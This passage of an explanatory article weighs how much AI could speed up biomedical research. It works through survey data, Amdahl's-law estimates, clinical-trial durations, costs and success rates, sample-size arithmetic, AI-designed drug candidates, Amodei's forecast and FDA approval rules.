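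If people did steer the search, the 21 hours don't include all the thinking behind it. Anthropic estimates that this kind of analysis would take experts weeks or months. Even if that is right, the search saved weeks on a project whose remaining experiments could take much longer.

### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

*AI in Science*, a 2026 survey, suggests that many scientists already have this problem. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech questioned 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who reported saving about seven hours a week with AI. But 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years. Gamble (2026) interviewed the study's co-leader, the economist Mihai Codreanu, in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*.

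Saving seven hours of a 40-hour week would make a researcher at most about 1.2 times as fast, and checking AI's output takes up part of the saved time. Almost nine in ten of those surveyed spent more than 10% of the saved time on checking, and nearly half spent more than a quarter of it. The share was highest in health and life sciences, where verifying a prediction often means running the experiment.

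A backlog shows that ideas are arriving faster than they can be tested, but not whether discoveries have sped up. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month, one idea in ten is right, and AI raises the monthly supply from ten ideas to thirty. The laboratory can still test only ten, so it would make about one discovery a month, as before, if it picked them at random, and about three if AI ranked the ideas perfectly. The actual rate lies between these and depends on how well the ranking predicts experimental results.

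The survey didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses. Codreanu suspects that most are worth investigating, and expects AI to help choose among them. About half the researchers surveyed said AI encouraged them towards safer projects. Safer ideas are more likely to be right, so a laboratory that tests them may report more successes while learning less from each one.

All these answers are researchers' own estimates, and similar estimates by programmers have proved unreliable. Still, the problem should be worst where tests are slow. About a quarter of the researchers, and nearly a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering, named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint.

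### How much faster could a whole project go?

Hebenstreit and colleagues used Amdahl's law to combine the speedups they had collected into an estimate for a complete biomedical project. Their example is a three-year project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of experiments. Biological processes, such as the growth of cells or tumours, fix the length of three of those 12 months. They judge that current AI could make both thinking and laboratory work about twice as fast. For highly advanced future AI with robots, they assume that thinking becomes 100 times faster and laboratory work 25 times faster.

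Current AI shortens the project to 19.5 months, a speedup of about 1.8. The advanced version shortens it to 3.6 months, a speedup of 10, and biology then takes 83% of the time instead of 8%. If AI sped up only the thinking and not the lab work, the project would still take 12.2 months even with the 100-fold gain.

The answer depends on the three fixed months. The next table keeps the 36-month project and their speedups but changes that number.

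| Fixed months | Speedup with current AI | Speedup with advanced AI and robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 50 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 21 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 2.9 |

Fixed time makes little difference with current AI, but with advanced AI it determines nearly everything.

The tenfold figure is probably optimistic. Hebenstreit and colleagues take the highest speedups from narrow tasks, such as writing an encyclopaedia-style article in 8 minutes, and apply them to all the thinking in a project. Some of that work involves waiting for other people. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average times of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval, and a study in which peer review took 17 weeks although each reviewer spent about six hours per round. If approvals still took three months, the advanced project would take 6.6 months, and the speedup would fall from 10 to about 5.5.

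Eight senior biomedical researchers they surveyed were sceptical too. Their own projects had lasted 72 months on average, and 73% of that time went on thinking, writing and other cognitive work. Seven of the eight thought the advanced speedups were too high for running experiments, and seven thought so for generating hypotheses, as did all seven who answered about designing experiments. The researchers found large gains more plausible for ethics approvals and manuscripts. One wrote that "the blood sampling of 200 individuals simply take[s] a definite time". All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit.

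Eight people can't establish how fast research will go, and they may have been picturing the tools of 2025. The review also deliberately leaves out the possibility that simulations will replace experiments, which could remove fixed time altogether, as AlphaFold did for many protein structures.

### Animal studies

Animal experiments are among the slowest in laboratory biology. A mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, and the pups need another six to eight weeks before they can breed, so a generation takes around ten weeks. Combining two mutations by crossing two strains takes at least two generations, or about five months. If researchers then follow the animals for three months after a treatment, the experiment takes about eight months, which analysis cannot shorten. In the 36-month example, eight fixed months would limit the speedup from advanced AI and robots to a factor of about 4.3.

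A laboratory with more money can use more animals, which reduces noise and lets it test several treatments at once, but the animals don't age any faster. The standard test of whether a chemical causes cancer in rats lasts about two years because it has to cover most of a rat's life.

Researchers can sometimes avoid a biological wait by changing the experiment. Gene editing lets them alter several genes in one embryo, which can remove generations of breeding. Cell-free synthesis removes the need to grow new cells for every protein. Shortening these waits becomes more valuable as AI speeds up the other steps of research. Developing the faster methods also takes experiments, since a laboratory has to confirm that the quick method gives the same answer as the slow one.

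## Clinical trials: results in years

Most compounds that work in mice fail in people, and finding that out takes years. Developers test a new drug in three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen volunteers take it while doctors check its safety and look for a suitable dose. Phase 2 tests whether it seems to help a few hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then asks a regulator, such as the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for permission to sell it.

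*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) uses trial contracts and FDA records for 2000 to 2018 to estimate the time, cost and success rate of each stage. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives newer success rates, for 2014 to 2023.

| Stage | People per trial | Months until the next stage | Cost per drug (2018 dollars) | Success, 2000–2018 | Success, 2014–2023 |
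|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | – | 31 | $11.8 million | 68% | – |
| Phase 1 | 51 | 17 | $7.1 million | 60% | 47% |
| Phase 2 | 235 | 27 | $21.0 million | 36% | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 630 | 26 | $89.3 million | 66% | 55% |
| FDA review | – | 16 | $2.6 million | 88% | 92% |

Success means moving on to the next stage, and the costs cover all the trials a drug needs in each phase, usually two or three. Multiplying the rates from phase 1 onwards gives a 12.5% chance of approval on the older figures and 6.7% on the newer ones. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, put it at 13.8% from a much larger sample of 21,143 compounds. The chance also varies about fourfold between diseases, from 19.1% for blood disorders to 4.5% for lung and airway diseases, according to Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates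 Falling?*

Most of the money spent on drug development goes to drugs that fail. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that an approved drug costs $172.7 million, counting only the spending on that drug. Including the drugs that failed raises this to $515.8 million, and including the return investors gave up while they waited raises it to $879.3 million. Other studies' estimates range from $314 million to $4.46 billion, depending on their data and assumptions.

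### Where the years go

The stage times in the table imply about 7.2 years from the first volunteer to approval. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) cites a longer median from the research company IQVIA: 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024.

Recruitment takes up much of that time. Doctors have to find people who have the right disease, meet the entry criteria and agree to take part, while other trials compete for the same people. Enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024. AI systems can search medical records for eligible patients, but they can't increase the number of people who have a rare disease.

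A clinical trial has to last for the full course of treatment and until the outcomes have had time to occur. A psoriasis drug can show its effect on the skin in 16 weeks, but a trial of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks has to run long enough for heart attacks to happen in the control group.

Other delays look more like office work. The FDA took an average of 16 months to review the drugs in Sertkaya and colleagues' data, and much of a review is reading and checking analyses. Between trials, a company studies its results, decides whether to continue, raises money and plans the next trial. The gaps between trials fell from a peak of 32 months in 2022 to 17 months, according to GuruFocus' *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics*, then grew by 3 months in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). AI could plausibly remove much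 of this delay.

If a drug takes 4 years to discover and 8 years to get through trials and review, instant discovery would cut the total from 12 years to 8, a speedup of only 1.5 times. AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed* reports that in November 2026, Novartis's chief executive forecast the same reduction within a decade.

Further speedup requires changing the trials, which lie on the critical path because each phase depends on the one before. One way is to merge phases. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* models a combined phase 2/3 trial for the nerve disease ALS, based on a real trial in which several drugs share the same clinics and organisation. The combined trial takes 37 months, compared with a typical 6.7 years for separate phases. Saving 3.6 years in the example would leave 4.4 years of trials and review, and the speedup with instant discovery would rise to 2.7.

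These speedups apply to one drug. With more money and more patients, a company could also test more candidates at once and bring more drugs to market each year.

### Stronger drugs need smaller trials

Better drugs can shorten trials, because a large benefit is easier to see than a small one. Statisticians describe a benefit by its standardised effect *d*, the difference between the average results of the two groups divided by the standard deviation between patients. The number of patients in each group (or "arm") is

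*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference when there is none to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*. The next table also assumes that the clinics together recruit 40 patients a month and follow each patient for a year.

| Standardised effect | Patients per arm | Recruitment | Recruitment and follow-up |
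|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (small) | 392 | 20 months | 32 months |
| 0.5 (medium) | 63 | 3 months | 15 months |
| 0.8 (large) | 25 | 1 month | 13 months |

A drug with four times the effect needs a sixteenth as many patients, which shortens the trial from 32 months to 13. Follow-up takes 12 of those 13 months.

A strong effect can shorten follow-up too if the trial counts events such as deaths. A standard formula for the number of deaths needed is 31.4/(ln *h*)², where *h* is the death rate on the drug divided by the rate without it. A trial needs about 247 deaths if the drug cuts the death rate by 30%, and about 65 if it halves the rate. With 2,500 patients and roughly 5% dying each year, reaching 247 deaths takes about two years and reaching 65 takes about six months.

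Choosing the right patients can shrink a trial as much as a stronger drug would. If a drug has an effect of 0.5 in half the patients and none in the rest, the average effect is 0.25, so a trial of everyone needs about 251 patients per arm. If doctors could identify the responders in advance and enroll only them, the trial would need 63 per arm. They would have to screen about twice as many people as they enrolled, but that is still only about half as many as the larger trial would enroll.

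Safety testing limits how small a trial can be. If none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, we can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 3 in *n* people. Ruling out a harm that affects one patient in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 patients, however well the drug works. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients by week 16, against 14% for an approved rival. A trial could detect a difference that large with about 60 patients per arm, but Takeda's phase 3 data cover nearly 3,000 patients.

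### Fewer failures

If fewer drugs failed, each approval would cost less even if trials got no shorter. Sertkaya and colleagues divide the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug at that stage reaches the market. A phase 2 programme costs $21 million, and about 21% of the drugs that enter phase 2 win approval, so phase 2 costs about $101 million per approval. The total for all five stages in the table is about $454 million per approved drug, compared with $132 million if no drug failed.

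| Change | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|
| None | $454 million |
| Phase 1 success rises from 60% to 80% | $406 million |
| Laboratory and animal tests become free | $315 million |
| Phase 2 success doubles to 72% | $306 million |

Doubling the phase 2 success rate would save slightly more money than making all the laboratory work free, and it would also reduce the number of patients needed. With average trial sizes and numbers of trials, an approval takes about 6,300 trial participants, most of them in trials of drugs that never reach the market. The higher success rate would cut that to about 4,800. If the supply of patients limits a field, the same number of patients could then produce about 30% more approved drugs.

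### Predictive validity

Drug research has sped up greatly before without a corresponding rise in approvals. Since 1950, chemists have become able to make hundreds of times as many molecules per person, and testing those molecules has been automated. Over the same period, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars has fallen about 80-fold, halving roughly every nine years, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend *Eroom's law* in 2012, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law.

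Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, argue that laboratory tests got worse at identifying useful drugs. They describe a test's fidelity by its *predictive validity*, the correlation between compounds' scores in a laboratory model, such as a dish of cells or a sick mouse, and their usefulness in people. In their calculations, a change of 0.1 in this correlation can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of compounds tested.

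As a simplified example, suppose usefulness and test scores both follow bell curves, and a company takes forward the top scorer of 10,000 compounds. That compound will score about 3.85 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between test scores and usefulness is 0.4, its expected usefulness is 0.4 × 3.85, or 1.54 standard deviations above average. Testing 100,000 compounds would increase this to 1.75, while testing the original 10,000 with a correlation of 0.5 would increase it to 1.93. With the better test, the company could match its original result by testing only about 600 compounds.

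Scannell and Bosley suggest that when a disease model predicts well, it soon yields effective drugs, which later become cheap generics, so companies turn to diseases whose models predict badly. Animal tests worked well for blood pressure and stomach acid, but mice with an artificial version of Alzheimer's disease have been a much poorer guide.

An AI system that only generated more candidates would add to the 10,000. A system that predicted how patients respond would raise the correlation, but it would have to learn from human data, which come mostly from past trials. AI companies seem to recognise this. AIAIAI.FYI lists a report in The Information that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are seeking drug data from biotechnology companies.

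Better evidence from people can also improve a drug's odds of success before phase 3. *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials* credits assessments based on *biomarkers*, measurable signs of what a drug is doing in the body, with raising Pfizer's phase 2 success rate from 19% to 53%. Pfizer also changed which drugs it pursued during those years, so biomarkers probably don't explain the whole increase.

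### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

AI-discovered drugs have so far failed in phase 2 about as often as other drugs, although they should fail less often if AI already predicts human responses better. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. Their success rate was 80% to 90% in phase 1, compared with a historical norm of about half, and about 40% in phase 2, which is typical.

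A newer comparison found the same pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-enabled programmes at small companies had a phase 1 success rate of 75% over three years, well above the rate for similar programmes without AI. The two groups had the same success rate in phase 2. Roland finds this encouraging, because if AI had merely pushed weak drugs through phase 1, the AI-enabled programmes should have failed more often in phase 2.

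The phase 1 gain may partly reflect the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' argument that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Phase 1 success is also an ambiguous measure. Norstella reports that the industry's rate fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40%, partly because companies now use biomarkers to drop ineffective drugs early, saving the cost of larger trials.

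No AI-discovered drug had won FDA approval as of October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). One of the most advanced is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. The company's software picked the target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. Hebenstreit and colleagues note that the company reported taking 18 months to get from discovery to a candidate ready for safety testing, which usually takes five to six years.

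The phase 2 trial gave 71 patients in China one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Average forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. With about 18 patients per arm, the sample-size formula shows that an effect would have to be at least about 0.93 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is larger than the conventional "large" effect. The result justifies a bigger trial but is weak evidence that the drug works.

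Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first patient in that bigger trial, a phase 3 study. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres and treat them for 52 weeks. If recruitment takes a year, the last patient will finish treatment in the autumn of 2028.

Insilico chose its candidate in early 2021, so about seven years passed between the start of the search and the first phase 3 patient. With ordinary discovery, the same steps would have taken about eleven years. The speedup so far is roughly 1.6 times, and it will shrink as phase 3 and regulatory review add years that AI did not shorten.

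Johnson (2026), in *ALOFT-IPF*, reports a phase 3 trial of admilparant, a conventional drug for the same disease. Bristol Myers Squibb gave about 1,255 patients one of two doses or a placebo for 52 weeks. The lower dose significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity, but the higher dose's effect was not statistically significant. With about 418 patients per arm, the trial could detect an effect size of about 0.2. If rentosertib's trial has two equal arms, it can reliably detect only effect sizes above about 0.3.

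Zasocitinib is further ahead, with an FDA decision due in March 2027, but whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed. Its discoverers at Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger started around 2016, mainly using physics-based simulation. Bristol Myers Squibb had already chosen the same target for its own drug, Sotyktu, which zasocitinib later beat. Computation produced a better molecule, but nobody had to discover that blocking this protein helps people with psoriasis. Predictive validity matters most for discoveries of that kind.

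Other candidates have failed. According to IntuitionLabs, Schrödinger stopped work on its drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two deaths that it linked to the treatment. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists one AI candidate that its developer dropped in phase 1 and another that failed an early phase 2 trial.

### Fifty to a hundred years in five to ten

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into the 5 to 10 years after such AI exists. He meant millions of copies of a system smarter than Nobel Prize winners that could plan experiments and direct robots or people to run them.

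Amodei accepts that experiments take time and that much of the work has to happen in sequence. But he argues that a small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing, drive most progress. Small groups of scientists often make these discoveries, sometimes years after they first became possible, which suggests that talent is scarcer than equipment. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because it is hard to measure the effects of drugs that barely work, so much better drugs would get through trials faster.

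The sample-size formula supports that last argument, since a trial of a strong drug needs far fewer patients. But the argument holds only if AI can find strong drugs for the diseases that remain, and phase 2 results don't yet show that it can. IntuitionLabs cites the chemist Derek Lowe's view that AI has not solved the two main problems, choosing the right target and predicting harm in people. The senior researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed also doubted that AI could greatly speed up experiments.

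A second difficulty is that researchers can use what they learn from one generation of medicines in patients to develop the next, and these generations have to come one after another. At 12 years per drug, 50 years allows about four generations. Fitting four into ten years would leave two and a half years for each, including discovery, trials and review. Fitting in a century's worth, about eight generations, would leave about 15 months for each. Some progress doesn't depend on earlier generations, because researchers can work on many diseases at once, and a field could skip generations if AI found the best drug first. But even two and a half years looks very short for a disease such as Alzheimer's, where it can take years to see whether a treatment slows the decline.

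Supporters could reply that present AI is a poor test of Amodei's forecast, which assumes much stronger systems. Most AI-derived drugs now in phase 2 come from systems that are several years old. Their record is therefore stronger evidence against claims that the acceleration has already begun than against the forecast.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

Amodei also points to the COVID-19 vaccines, which went from design to use within a year. Moderna's vaccine has a well-documented timeline.

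| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle the vaccine's design |
| 16 March | The first phase 1 volunteer gets a dose |
| 27 July | Phase 3 begins, with a target of 30,000 volunteers |
| 30 November | Moderna applies for emergency authorisation |
| 18 December | The FDA grants it |

The design took two of the 342 days, so an instant design would have saved less than 1% of the time. That speed depended on years of earlier work on messenger RNA and related coronaviruses.

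The time savings came from the rest of the process. Companies overlapped the phases and made vaccine before they knew whether it worked, and government money covered much of the financial risk. Phase 3 recruited its 30,000 volunteers in about three months. Infections were common, so cases accumulated quickly, and the effect was large enough to show in the first analysis, after only 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccine group. The FDA took 18 days to review the application.

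The remaining waits were mostly biological. Volunteers got two doses four weeks apart, and the FDA wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose. Together, these waits took up about three of the four months between the start of phase 3 and the application.

Few diseases offer the same conditions. Governments won't pay for factories in advance for every drug, and most illnesses don't spread through a population in months or show their outcome in days. CureVac's vaccine was developed in the same rush and also used messenger RNA, but it was less than 50% effective in its main trial. Researchers have tested HIV vaccines since the 1980s without finding one that works well enough to approve, so better ideas could save decades there.

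The trials also missed rare harms. Heart muscle inflammation, mainly in young men after the second dose, became clear only once millions of people had received the vaccines. A trial with 15,000 people in the vaccine group can't reliably detect a side effect that affects one person in 20,000.

### Surrogate endpoints and lighter rules

Trials for slow diseases can save the most time by using a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. For example, a trial might measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes. A cancer trial that waits for deaths may take years, while a scan can show within months whether a tumour has shrunk. Amodei says that researchers would need reliable biomarkers of ageing to test treatments for it quickly, because each result would otherwise take decades.

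A drug can also improve a surrogate while harming patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with many irregular beats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo in about 1,500 patients. Over an average of ten months, 63 patients died on the drugs and 26 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but more than doubled the death rate.

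Since 1992, the FDA has granted *accelerated approval* to drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Companies must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 such approvals of cancer treatments for more than five years and found that 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. In 2021, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, although its two large trials had produced conflicting results on whether it slowed the disease. The maker abandoned the drug in 2024. A law passed in 2022 lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants an accelerated approval.

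More recent changes aim to speed up approval. In 2025, the FDA introduced vouchers for drugs that match national priorities, with a target review time of one to two months. It also described a route to approval for treatments made for one or a few patients with rare genetic diseases, where an ordinary trial is impossible. In early 2026, its leaders said that the default requirement for new drugs would become one main trial with supporting evidence, instead of two main trials.

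Dropping the second trial saves time and requires fewer patients, but the risk of approving drugs that don't work depends on how good the candidates are. If 100 drugs reach phase 3 and 30 of them work, 24 of the 30 would pass a single trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit, along with about 2 of the 70 that don't work. If approval required success in two such trials, only 19 of the working drugs would pass, but almost none of the others would. If only 10 of the 100 work, 8 of them would pass a single trial along with about 2 that don't work, so more than a fifth of the new medicines would be ineffective. AI would make relying on a single trial safer if it improved predictive validity, but riskier if it only filled phase 3 with plausible candidates.
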